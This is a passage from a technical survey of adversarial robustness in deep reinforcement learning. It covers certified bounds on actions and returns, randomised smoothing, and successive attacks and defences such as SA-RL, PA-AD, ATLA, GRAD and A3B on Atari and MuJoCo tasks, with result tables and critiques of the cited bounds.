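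For this guarantee, Everett and colleagues assume that the network has learned the optimal Q-values exactly. If it had, losses of at most c per step would total at most c/(1 − γ) over an episode, and the agent would have a certified return. With c = 0.65 and γ = 0.99, the total loss could reach 65. Real networks only estimate Q, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) object in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that CARRL essentially guarantees the stability of that estimate, not the reward.

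On the cart-pole task, where the highest score is 200, an attack with ε = 0.075 reduced the ordinary DQN's score to 105. CARRL, with an allowance of 0.1, scored 200 under the same attack. But the attack was a single gradient step designed to mislead the ordinary DQN rule, and it didn't account for CARRL's different way of choosing actions. An attack designed for CARRL might lower its score. Too large an allowance also makes the agent too cautious. In a collision-avoidance task, a robot with a very large allowance moved away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

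Finding the exact minimum of a network's output over a box of inputs is NP-complete, so Everett and colleagues used fast bounds instead. These seem to have been good enough, since a slower, tighter method led to the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. In Pong, they avoided the problem by allowing the attacker only to shift the ball down by a few pixels. The agent could then check every possible position, but the guarantee covers only that kind of shift.

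### Training a network to resist changes

A network trained in the ordinary way usually has bounds too loose to prove anything. Regularised training addresses this by minimising L_RL + λL_robust, where L_RL is the usual training loss, L_robust is a robustness penalty and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The state-adversarial penalty of Zhang and colleagues comes in several versions. For a DQN (SA-DQN), with a* as the action the network prefers in the true state, it is

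L_robust = Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The inner maximum is positive if some permitted observation makes another action overtake a*. Once a* leads by at least the small margin c throughout B(s), the penalty stops pushing. For PPO with continuous actions (SA-PPO), the network outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and the penalty measures how far an attacker can move that mean:

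L_robust = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Training can estimate the inner maximum with either a gradient search or a convex relaxation. The search may underestimate the maximum, which leaves the problem described in the previous section, whereas relaxation gives an upper bound. In the small network, the exact maximum of Q(s, 2) − Q(s, 1) is −0.2, but the interval bound is +0.4, so training with intervals would keep changing the weights until the bound fell below zero, which would prove the action safe. This is why networks trained with relaxation are much easier to certify afterwards.

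RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, applies the same kind of bound to the training loss itself. Andam and colleagues restate it for PPO. Ordinary PPO uses the advantage A(s, a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s, and the ratio r of the action's new probability to its old one. RADIAL replaces the new probability with the most harmful one that the output bounds allow, which is the lowest if A ≥ 0 and the highest if A < 0. With r′ as the resulting ratio and κ as PPO's clipping width, the penalty is

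L_robust = −E[ min( r′A, clip(r′, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)·A ) ]

So if a good action has a probability of 0.8 but the bounds only guarantee 0.5, it counts as 0.5.

WocaR (Liang and colleagues, 2022) tries to look further ahead. It trains a second value function for an agent under continuing attack:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

Here A_adv(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could provoke in s′. The penalty is the PPO loss with the ordinary ratio r and with Q_wc in place of the advantage:

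L_robust = −E[ min( r·Q_wc, clip(r, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)·Q_wc ) ]

This addresses the weakness in the two-step example, where the attacker accepted a high first reward to reach state D. An exact solution of the recursion would be a certificate if no action were missing from A_adv. In practice, WocaR learns Q_wc from samples, so its estimate can be too high.

### From steady actions to a bound on return

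The theoretical case for the state-adversarial penalty is a bound that Zhang and colleagues derived and Andam and colleagues corrected. It uses the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Let D(s) be the largest distance that a permitted false observation can produce in state s. Then

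J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ [ 2 max|R| / (1 − γ)² ] · E[D(s)]

The average runs over the states that the policy visits when nobody interferes, with later steps counting for less.

A simplified argument shows where the square comes from. If the same episode is run twice, once with an attacker and once without, the two runs coincide until the attacker first changes an action. In state s, this happens with probability at most D(s). With discounting, there are effectively 1/(1 − γ) steps at which it could happen. The bound then treats all later reward as lost, which contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

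With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 20,000, whereas the largest possible return is 100. The bound is therefore vacuous when the average change exceeds 0.005. The uncorrected multiplier was 19,802, so the error made little difference here. In a task that never ends, one could subtract ½ from every reward, which halves the multiplier without affecting the gap, but the threshold would rise only to 0.01.

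A DQN picks its action deterministically, so D(s) is either 0 or 1, and 0.005 means that the attacker can change the action in one of every 200 visited states. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 points, that rate would have to be at most one in 2,000. Yet a single changed action is often harmless. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a changed paddle movement in Pong while the ball is moving away.

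Andam and colleagues also derived bounds containing the RADIAL and WocaR terms. For RADIAL, with actions a drawn from the policy under its worst attacker,

J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ −E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + [ 2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)² ] · E[D(s)]

The first term estimates the damage done by the provoked actions, and the second accounts for the attacked agent drifting into different states. The WocaR bound has the same form, with the worst-case advantage in the first term, actions drawn from the unattacked policy, and twice the original bound's multiplier. Because the state-adversarial penalty appears in all of these bounds, Andam and colleagues conclude that theory explains why adding it to the other methods helps in practice.

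For RADIAL this is reasonable, but the WocaR bound adds nothing to the original bound. By a standard identity, which the paper's own appendix uses, its first term equals minus the gap on the left-hand side. Moving that term to the left and dividing by two gives back the original bound.

Their new training method uses these bounds as constraints. It raises λ when the estimated gap exceeds a tolerated loss, such as 20% of the return, and lowers λ otherwise. To keep training stable, they leave some terms out of the bounds and replace the largest possible reward with the largest one observed. A policy that satisfies the resulting constraint has no certificate, so its robustness has to be tested with attacks.

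### Certified actions and attacked returns for the same policy

In a rare direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN on four Atari games with ε = 1/255, using either PGD or convex relaxation for the inner maximum. For each policy, they measured the return under a ten-step PGD attack and the share of actions for which they could prove that no permitted attack would change the action.

| Game | Inner maximum | No attack | Under PGD | Certified actions |
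|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0% |
| Pong | Relaxation | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | PGD | 33.9 | 23.7 | 0% |
| Freeway | Relaxation | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | PGD | 1,245 | 1,006 | 0% |
| BankHeist | Relaxation | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | PGD | 34,032 | 20,402 | 0% |
| RoadRunner | Relaxation | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Both Pong policies won every point under PGD, so the attack test does not distinguish them, but only one has a proof of robustness. The other's 0% certification rate means only that the bounds were too loose to prove that an attacker cannot change its actions. On Freeway, the certified policy scored about 4 points less without an attack.

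We can close most of the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the certified Pong policy's worst-case return. If every action in an episode is certified, no permitted attack can alter that episode. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 episodes, and in all of them every action was certified and the return was 21. Ordinary episodes, unlike attacks, come from one fixed distribution, so the 3/n rule applies to them. If the 50 episodes were independent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all episodes contain an uncertified action. Even if the policy lost every one of those by 21 points, its average return would be about 18.5. Its worst-case return under this attack limit is therefore between about 18.5 and 21.

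This does not work for the other two games. In BankHeist, 1.6% of actions lack a proof, so in an episode of 1,000 decisions there are 16 steps at which the attacker might send the game into states nobody has checked. The total variation bound does not help either, because an average change of 0.016 is over the threshold of 0.005 for γ = 0.99. The attacked return of 1,232 therefore has no useful lower bound to go with it. In RoadRunner, where more than half the actions lack a proof, the PGD result is again the only evidence. Zhang and colleagues thought a certified return was out of reach for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex.

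### Randomised smoothing for a single action

In randomised smoothing, the agent makes many copies of its observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and averages the Q-values that the network computes for them. If an attacker shifts the observation slightly, the distribution of noisy copies hardly changes, so the average cannot change much, even if the network's Q-values vary sharply between nearby observations. The method therefore does not need to propagate bounds through the network.

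Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, turn this into a radius within which the action stays the same. Let Q̃₁ and Q̃₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, after rescaling all Q-values to lie between 0 and 1, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The radius is

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(Q̃₁) − Φ⁻¹(Q̃₂) ]

With Q̃₁ = 0.8, Q̃₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.05 × (0.84 − 0) = 0.042. The averages are estimated from a finite sample, so the radius must also allow for sampling error. With 10,000 noisy copies and 99% confidence for each average, either could be off by up to 0.015, which reduces the radius to about 0.038.

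More noise makes the radius larger for given averages, but it also makes the Q-values of different actions harder to tell apart, so each task has a best σ. The range of a network's Q-values is unknown in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large set of states and clip any output that falls outside it. The proof then applies to the policy that adds noise, clips and averages, not to the original network used directly.

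They tested nine training methods this way. On Pong, the radius rose and fell periodically during play. An attacker that could choose when to attack would presumably wait until the radius was small.

### Smoothing over a whole episode

Wu and colleagues certify a return by extending the action certificates with a search. In any state where the attacker's limit exceeds the certified radius, the search follows each action that the attacker might provoke. The lowest total over all branches is the certified return, so a harmless change of action does not lower it. The number of branches can grow exponentially. For example, twenty uncertain steps with two possible actions each give over a million branches. When Wu and colleagues attacked the policies they had certified, the returns were often close to the certified bounds. In those cases, the attack and the proof together show that the attack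 was nearly the worst possible and the bound nearly as high as it could be. The result covers episodes of limited length in four environments: two Atari games, a highway simulation and cart-pole.

They also offer a certificate that requires less computation, which treats the perturbations of an entire episode as one long input and smooths over it. This argument appears to require a sequence of perturbations fixed in advance, but a real attacker can observe the agent's random noise and adapt.

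Kumar and colleagues solved that problem. They give the attacker a budget B for the whole episode:

√( Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ) ≤ B

where ‖δₜ‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation at step t. The attacker may divide the budget as it likes and may react to everything that has happened so far. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to its observation at every step. Their main lemma shows that, for the purpose of the bound, no adaptive attacker is worse than a very simple one, which spends the entire budget on the first number of the first observation. The rest is a calculation about one normal distribution shifted by B. If the noisy policy reaches a certain score with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any attack within the budget it still does so with probability at least

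Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Suppose a cart-pole policy run with noise of σ = 0.2 reaches a score of 200 in 95% of episodes. Under any attack with budget B = 0.2, it still reaches 200 with probability at least Φ(1.645 − 1) = 0.74, so its average score is at least 148. For B = 0.4, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.36 and the guaranteed average to 72.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound is tight by constructing a task and policy that attain it. Improving the formula therefore requires facts about the particular task, and the bound may be very pessimistic for an actual game. They report that on Pong and cart-pole, the certified averages of their smoothed agents exceeded the measured averages of undefended agents under attack. This shows that smoothing is a useful defence, but because the comparison is between different policies, it does not show how close the certified averages were to the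 smoothed agents' actual worst-case averages.

### Other norms and risk-sensitive returns

A later method, ReCePS (Mu and colleagues, 2024), bounds the expected return directly instead of through the probability of reaching a score. It solves a small convex problem to find the lowest expected return among all distributions over episodes that are close enough to the unattacked one. With a suitable measure of closeness, the method also handles attackers with a limit on the total size of their changes (the ℓ1 norm) or on how many numbers they change.

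Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, adapted this to users who dislike uncertain outcomes. With X as the return, they certify

(1/β) · log E[exp(βX)], with β < 0

which is roughly the mean of X plus β/2 times its variance. A policy that earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.90, but at β = −0.6 this measure gives it only 0.87.

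An attack with an ℓ1 budget of ε can shift the distribution over episodes by a total variation distance of at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. Li and colleagues used σ = 0.05 in the Lunar Lander task, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. A budget of 0.05 then allows a distance of up to 0.38, and a budget of 0.2 allows up to 0.95, which is enough to move nearly all the probability to the worst outcomes. Their curves continue up to a budget of 1.

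Their derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They defend this by noting that an early error affects everything after it, which is true, but a later attack could still be worse. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, the lemma of Kumar and colleagues seems to supply the missing justification, since it shows that spreading the attack over the episode cannot increase the distance.

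The experiments compared policies trained with different degrees of risk aversion. On Lunar Lander, the certified values improved as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and dropped at −0.8. Risk-averse training generally helped even when the certificate was for the plain average return, especially with large budgets. A machine-maintenance task suggests why. An early repair costs 2 and a repair after breakdown costs 5, so a risk-averse policy repairs sooner, and a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. But Li and colleagues report no returns under attack, so we cannot tell how far the certified values are below the real worst case.

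### Limits that do not match

A certified value and an attacked value enclose the worst case only if both use the same policy and the same limit, and published limits often differ. A Euclidean limit of 0.1 per step over 200 steps allows a total of 0.1 × √200 ≈ 1.41. For the cart-pole policy above, a whole-episode limit of 1.41 reduces the guaranteed probability of scoring 200 from 74% to less than one in ten million. A whole-episode limit of 0.2 allows only 0.014 per step if the attacker spreads it evenly, but the attacker may also use all of it in one step, which a limit of 0.1 per step would forbid.

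The choice of norm matters just as much for images. Changing all 28,224 numbers in a Pong observation by one brightness step (1/255) produces a Euclidean distance of 168/255, or 0.66. The radius of 0.042 computed earlier is far smaller. It covers an equal change to every pixel only up to about a sixteenth of a brightness step, but it also covers a change of almost eleven steps to a single pixel, which the 1/255 limit excludes.

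A certificate covers only changes within its limit. Moving the Pong ball sideways by one pixel changes a few pixel values by much more than 1/255, so even the policy with 100% certified actions has no guarantee against it. Policies trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL have failed under ordinary changes to the picture.

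## Experiments with stronger attackers inside the same limit

Policies have also failed against attackers that stayed within the original limit but searched it more effectively. From 2020 to 2023, researchers published a series of such attackers and tested them on policies that had withstood earlier ones. Most of these experiments used the MuJoCo robots. The results up to 2024 apply to the particular policies tested, and a policy trained today might do better or worse. The comparisons between attackers are still useful because usually only the search changes, while the policy and ε stay the same.

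### Early adversarial training under test

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested DQNs trained with attacks on half of their frames. In Pong, the adversarially trained policy averaged 10.1 without an attack and −21 under ten steps of PGD with ε = 1/255. An ordinary DQN averaged 21 without an attack and −21 with one, so adversarial training lowered the normal score by about 11 points without improving the score under attack. In RoadRunner, the adversarially trained policy's score fell from 22,944 to 14 under attack.

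On the robots, policies attacked during training learned very little. An ordinary PPO policy scored 3,168 on Hopper, while one attacked at half of its training steps scored only 174 and one attacked at every step scored 6. When the same group tried this kind of training again in 2021, the Hopper policy reached 2,755, so the earlier failure was not inevitable. The 2021 policy is a better test of what adversarial training achieves, and two stronger attackers were available by then.

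### Robust Sarsa

Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, described earlier, follows a critic's gradient to an observation that makes the policy choose a low-value action. In corrected form, each step is

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π( ŝₖ − α · ∇ Q(s, π(ŝₖ)) )

where the gradient is taken with respect to ŝₖ. The true state s stays fixed as the first argument of Q, because that is where the action takes effect. Pattanaik and colleagues had put the false observation in both places, and Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful. It still depends on a good critic, and PPO does not provide one of the right kind.

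Robust Sarsa (RS) trains a new critic just for the attack. The attacker runs the finished policy and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action, the sequence that gives the Sarsa learning algorithm its name. It then fits Q by minimising

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum fits Q to the observed rewards. The second penalises sharp changes in Q when the action changes slightly, because the slopes of a jagged function can point in misleading directions. Zhang and colleagues trained 30 critics with different settings for each policy and reported the lowest return.

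Their other new attack, maximal action difference (MAD), looks for the permitted observation that changes the policy's action distribution most. The SA-PPO penalty keeps this change small during training, so a good score under MAD mainly confirms that the penalty worked. One SA-PPO policy for Hopper earned 3,704 without interference but, with ε = 0.075, earned 3,443 under MAD and only 1,236 under RS. RS caused the larger drop through small changes in the action that greatly reduced the reward.

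### SA-RL, a trained attacker

The critic in RS estimates value as if the attack ended after the current step. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues removed this assumption by training the attacker with PPO, an approach justified by their lemma about the attacker's decision problem. Later papers call the attack SA-RL. The attacker is a neural network, and the policy is part of its environment. At every step, the network receives the true state and outputs one change for each number in the observation. The program clips these changes to ε, passes the altered observation to the policy and carries out the policy's action.

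On an undefended Ant policy, RS reduced the return from 5,687 to 268, which means the robot almost stopped moving. SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards. The result depends on the attacker's learning rates and other settings, so Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers for each policy and reported the lowest return.

The table compares ordinary PPO policies with policies that Zhang and colleagues hardened against Pattanaik and colleagues' critic attack.

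| Task and ε | Policy | No attack | Critic attack | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | Ordinary | 3,167 | 1,464 | 794 | 636 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | Hardened | 2,755 | 2,681 | 1,219 | 291 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Ordinary | 4,472 | 3,424 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | Hardened | 4,058 | 4,058 | 1,713 | 733 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Ordinary | 5,687 | 4,934 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, 0.15 | Hardened | 3,469 | 3,469 | 1,289 | −672 |
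| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Ordinary | 7,117 | 5,761 | 489 | −660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | Hardened | 5,241 | 5,440 | 1,602 | 447 |

On Hopper, the critic attack reduced the ordinary policy's return by more than half but the hardened policy's by only 3%. Under RS, which was not used in training, the hardened policies earned higher returns than the ordinary ones on all four tasks. Under SA-RL, however, they earned lower returns on Hopper and Walker2d, and the Hopper difference is much too large to be sampling error. A tester who used only the critic attack and RS would have concluded that adversarial training made every robot more robust.

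(On Walker2d and Ant, the hardened policy's returns with and without the critic attack are identical, even in their standard deviations. Either the attack had no effect at all or the published table repeats a number.)

### ATLA: training against a learned attacker

To defend against their own attack, Zhang and colleagues developed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which updates the policy and an SA-RL attacker in turn. They combined it with a smoothness penalty similar to SA-PPO's. They also gave the policy a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next, because memory can help a policy under attack.

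The contribution of each part differed between tasks. On Ant, the lowest return under six attacks was 33 for ATLA alone, 716 with the LSTM, and 3,765 with both the LSTM and the penalty. SA-PPO, which uses the penalty but trains without an attacker, scored 2,511, and an LSTM policy with ordinary training scored −513. Most of the measured robustness on Ant therefore seems to have come from the penalty. On Hopper, ATLA alone scored 976, close to SA-PPO's 1,076, and the full combination scored 1,772.

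Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method, ranked them by their worst return under four older attacks, and tested the median policy with SA-RL to avoid reporting a lucky run. Robustness also varied within a single training run. The full Hopper policy had a return of 3,181 under RS when training was 80% complete and 2,244 at the end.

The full method performed best on every task under the attacks then available. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, RS lowered its reward more than SA-RL did, even though SA-RL has the better objective. One would expect this if training against SA-RL had made the policy's remaining weaknesses harder for SA-RL to find.

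### PA-AD: choosing the action first

SA-RL's objective is correct, but its search can be very hard when the observations are images. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested SA-RL on an ordinary Pong DQN with ε = 0.0002, and the policy still scored 20 out of 21. A simple gradient attack that only makes the policy's preferred action less likely reduced the score to −10.

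Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD, reduced the score to −21. A false observation can affect the return only by changing what the policy does, so PA-AD splits the attack into two parts. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the policy's behaviour should change. An "actor" then uses gradient search, with no learning, to look for the permitted observation that comes closest to producing that change.

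For a policy that always takes its preferred action, the director names a target action â, and the actor solves

max over ŝ in B(s) of [ π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ) ]

If the result is positive, the policy takes the target action. For a stochastic policy, the director chooses which way to shift the action probabilities, such as towards action 2 and away from action 1, and the actor shifts them as far as the limit allows. For a robot, the director chooses target joint torques, and the actor brings the policy's output as close to them as it can.

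This makes the learned part much smaller. In Pong, the director chooses one of six actions instead of a change to each of 28,224 pixels. In Ant, it chooses 8 torques, whereas SA-RL chooses 111 changes to the observation.

Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, paired with an actor that solves its problem exactly, does as much harm as any attacker within the same limit. This is because, if a small shift in the action probabilities in one state lowers the return, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it further, so the actor can always make the largest shift the limit allows. In practice, the director is a trained network and the actor is an approximate search, and either may fall short of the optimum. PA-AD also needs the policy's gradients, which SA-RL does not.

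### The same policies under three successive attackers

Sun and colleagues then attacked SA-PPO and the full version of ATLA. They also trained PA-ATLA, which replaces SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating loop. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. For SA-PPO and ATLA, the figures without attack and under the two older attacks match those of Zhang and colleagues, so Sun and colleagues appear to have tested PA-AD on the same policies.

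| Task and ε | Policy | No attack | RS (2020) | SA-RL (2021) | PA-AD (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
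| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | ATLA | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant, 0.15 | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, 0.15 | ATLA | 5,359 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD beat both older attacks on all eight SA-PPO and ATLA policies. The older tests had therefore overestimated every policy's worst-case return at the same ε, by at least 220 points (SA-PPO on Hopper) and as much as 3,807 (SA-PPO on Ant). The ATLA policy for Ant kept 70% of its nominal return under the stronger of the older attacks, but only 4% under PA-AD.

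Weaker attacks can also give a misleading comparison between training methods. On HalfCheetah, the worst return under the older attacks was 4,806 for ATLA and 3,028 for SA-PPO. Under the stronger PA-AD attack, ATLA's lead shrank from 1,778 points to 64, which is well within sampling error.

These experiments cannot show that PA-AD is the strongest possible attack, and the older SA-RL did more damage in at least two cases. On Hopper, PA-ATLA earned 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but only 1,529 under SA-RL. A tester who used only PA-AD would have overestimated the policy's worst-case return by at least 992 points. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy earned −660 under SA-RL and −356 under PA-AD. On the other three tasks, PA-AD was still the most harmful of the three attacks on PA-ATLA, so training against an attack does not always disable it.

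Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a return of 2,168 for SA-PPO on Walker2d under RS, and 2,076 when they combined RS with MAD. In 2021, they reported 3,808 under RS for what seems to be the same policy, with the same ε and the same nominal return. If it is the same policy, both 2020 attacks had already lowered the return further than SA-RL did a year later, when it reached 2,908. Keeping the lowest return ever measured guards against such differences, provided that the policy and the limit are the same.

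Sun and colleagues instead ranked the policies by their average return across several attacks, including random noise. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 against 3,178), even though its lowest return is worse. Adding more weak attacks would raise both averages without making either policy more robust. PA-ATLA ranks first on all four tasks by both average and lowest return, but when Sun and colleagues published these results, no one had yet tested it against an attacker newer than the one used to train it.

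### Temporally coupled attacks

The next attacker did more damage by obeying an additional restriction. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, argued that real disturbances rarely change direction completely from one step to the next. Wind that blows hard from one side will probably still do so a moment later. With pₜ as the change to the observation at step t, their attacker must satisfy

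‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄, the most a sensor error can change in one step, to a fifth of ε. On Hopper, where ε = 0.075, an attacker then needs ten steps to move an error from −0.075 to 0.075.

Every coupled attack also stays within the original limit, so the best coupled attacker cannot be stronger than the best attacker without the coupling restriction. If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the restriction has no effect.

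Trained attackers behaved differently. Against a policy trained with WocaR, the coupled attacker did the most damage with ε̄ around 0.02. As Liang and colleagues loosened the restriction beyond that, the policy's return rose. An exact search cannot do worse with more options, so the looser searches must have missed attacks that the tighter one found. We can therefore tell that a trained attacker fell short of the worst case without knowing what the worst case is.

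Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons: the restriction leaves the attacker fewer choices at each step, so it learns more easily, and a robot can balance better against alternating pushes than against a steady push in one direction. In their illustrations, the WocaR robot kept its balance under the standard attack but tended to fall to one side under the coupled one.

### GRAD: keeping a population of attackers

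Their defence, GRAD, uses policy-space response oracles, a version of the double oracle procedure that trains new networks instead of computing exact best responses. The procedure keeps old attackers on its list, so a new policy cannot simply lose its resistance to them, as it can in ATLA.

Liang and colleagues proved that GRAD approaches an equilibrium in tasks with a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions, provided that every newly trained policy or attacker is within a small distance of the exact best response. The guarantee does not extend to the experiments, because the robots have continuous actions and nobody can measure how far a trained attacker is from the best one.

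The experiments trained new attackers from scratch against each finished policy. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative. Liang and colleagues also tried a variant that applies the restriction to the average of the last ten changes instead of the most recent one. It produced these returns:

| Task | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
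|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,334 | 2,256 | 2,869 |
| Walker2d | 2,137 | 2,619 | 3,134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,669 | 4,228 | 4,439 |
| Ant | 2,689 | 3,229 | 3,617 |
| Humanoid | 1,573 | 2,017 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better of the other two ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. Some of that lead may come from longer training, since GRAD was trained for 10 million steps on the easier robots and 20 million on the harder ones, while the ATLA baselines were trained for 2 million and 10 million.

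The choice of test attackers is a more serious problem. GRAD trained against coupled PA-AD attackers, and the reported attacks on its observations were also versions of PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues chose because they considered it the strongest attack available. The PA-ATLA results on Hopper had already shown that a policy trained against PA-AD can be much weaker against SA-RL. The GRAD results are therefore good evidence that it resists new attackers from the family it trained on, but much less evidence about other families.

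### Adapting after deployment

All the defences described so far produce a policy that stays fixed after training. *PROTECTED*, introduced in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024), adapts its behaviour to the attacker it faces, because real attackers are often weaker than the worst case. For instance, they may be able to interfere only occasionally because the sensors are well protected. Against such attackers, a policy built for the worst case gives up return unnecessarily.

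During training, PROTECTED builds a small set of non-dominated policies, meaning that no alternative to any of them does at least as well against every attacker and better against some. After deployment, it chooses one policy for each episode, giving more weight to those that have earned high returns. The weight therefore moves to a policy with a high nominal return when the attacker does little, and to a more cautious one when the attacker is strong.

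Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, object that this adaptation uses about 800 complete episodes against the attacker. A self-driving car, for example, could crash before it had adapted. The objection matters less where a bad episode does little harm and the same attacker keeps coming back. They also tested PROTECTED with and without adaptation. Under the PA-AD attack, adaptation raised the return by 686 points on Hopper and by 2,080 on HalfCheetah.

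### Reasoning about the true state

Belaire and colleagues also criticise adversarial training itself, saying it "often fails to generalize well to out-of-sample adversaries". The results for ATLA under PA-AD support this criticism. But they go too far when they cite Mądry and colleagues to claim that stronger adversaries can always be found. The experiments Mądry and colleagues ran on image classifiers suggested the opposite, since none of their further attacks did much more damage than PGD.

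Their alternative does not train against a particular attacker. The policy receives an observation ŝ that may be false, and training estimates which true states could lie behind it. The estimate is a belief b(s), a probability for each of a number of candidate states within ε of ŝ. In the version called A3B, each candidate receives a score

z(s) = KL( π(ŝ) ‖ π(s) ) / KL( π(ν(s)) ‖ π(s) )

and its probability is proportional to exp(z(s)). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, and ν(s) is the observation that a 50-step PGD attack would show in state s. The score compares the disruption that ŝ would cause in state s with the most that PGD could cause there. If an attacker in state s could have done much better than ŝ, then s is probably not the true state.

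Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Their probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. If PGD finds the most disruptive observation, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no candidate can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as another. The belief therefore rules out no candidate, which makes it cautious but rather uninformative.

Training then penalises the difference between the reward that the policy would earn if ŝ were true and the reward it can expect under the belief, added up over future steps:

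δ(ŝ) = R(ŝ, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γE[ δ(ŝ′) ]

The PPO version subtracts λδ from the usual advantage, so the policy learns to avoid actions that work well only if the observation is accurate. A simpler version, A2B, gives more weight to candidate states in which the policy would have acted very differently.

Belaire and colleagues trained a PA-AD attacker for 500 episodes against each finished policy. Each table entry gives the return without an attack, then the return under PA-AD.

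| Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 3,136 → 2,387 | 4,594 → 3,895 | 5,220 → 4,148 | 5,421 → 2,779 |
| PROTECTED, no adaptation | 3,573 → 2,210 | 5,019 → 4,480 | 4,777 → 2,331 | 4,620 → 3,103 |
| PROTECTED, with adaptation | 3,652 → 2,896 | 6,319 → 5,803 | 7,095 → 4,411 | 5,769 → 4,312 |
| A3B | 3,766 → 2,580 | 5,341 → 4,931 | 5,538 → 4,478 | 5,580 → 3,205 |

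Among the methods that do not adapt after deployment, A3B did best on all four tasks, with returns 8% to 27% above WocaR's. PROTECTED with adaptation beat A3B on three of the four.

Belaire and colleagues also tested A3B under MAD with ε = 0.15 and PGD with ε = 0.1, where it lost less, earning 3,370 and 3,465 on Hopper. But these attacks are close to the one A3B is designed for. It computes its belief by assuming that the attacker changes the action distribution as much as possible, which is MAD's objective, and it uses PGD to represent that attacker. PA-AD is the more demanding test, because its director may choose a small change now that leads to a large loss later. An attacker designed around the belief formula would be more demanding still, since it could choose observations that make the true state look unlikely.

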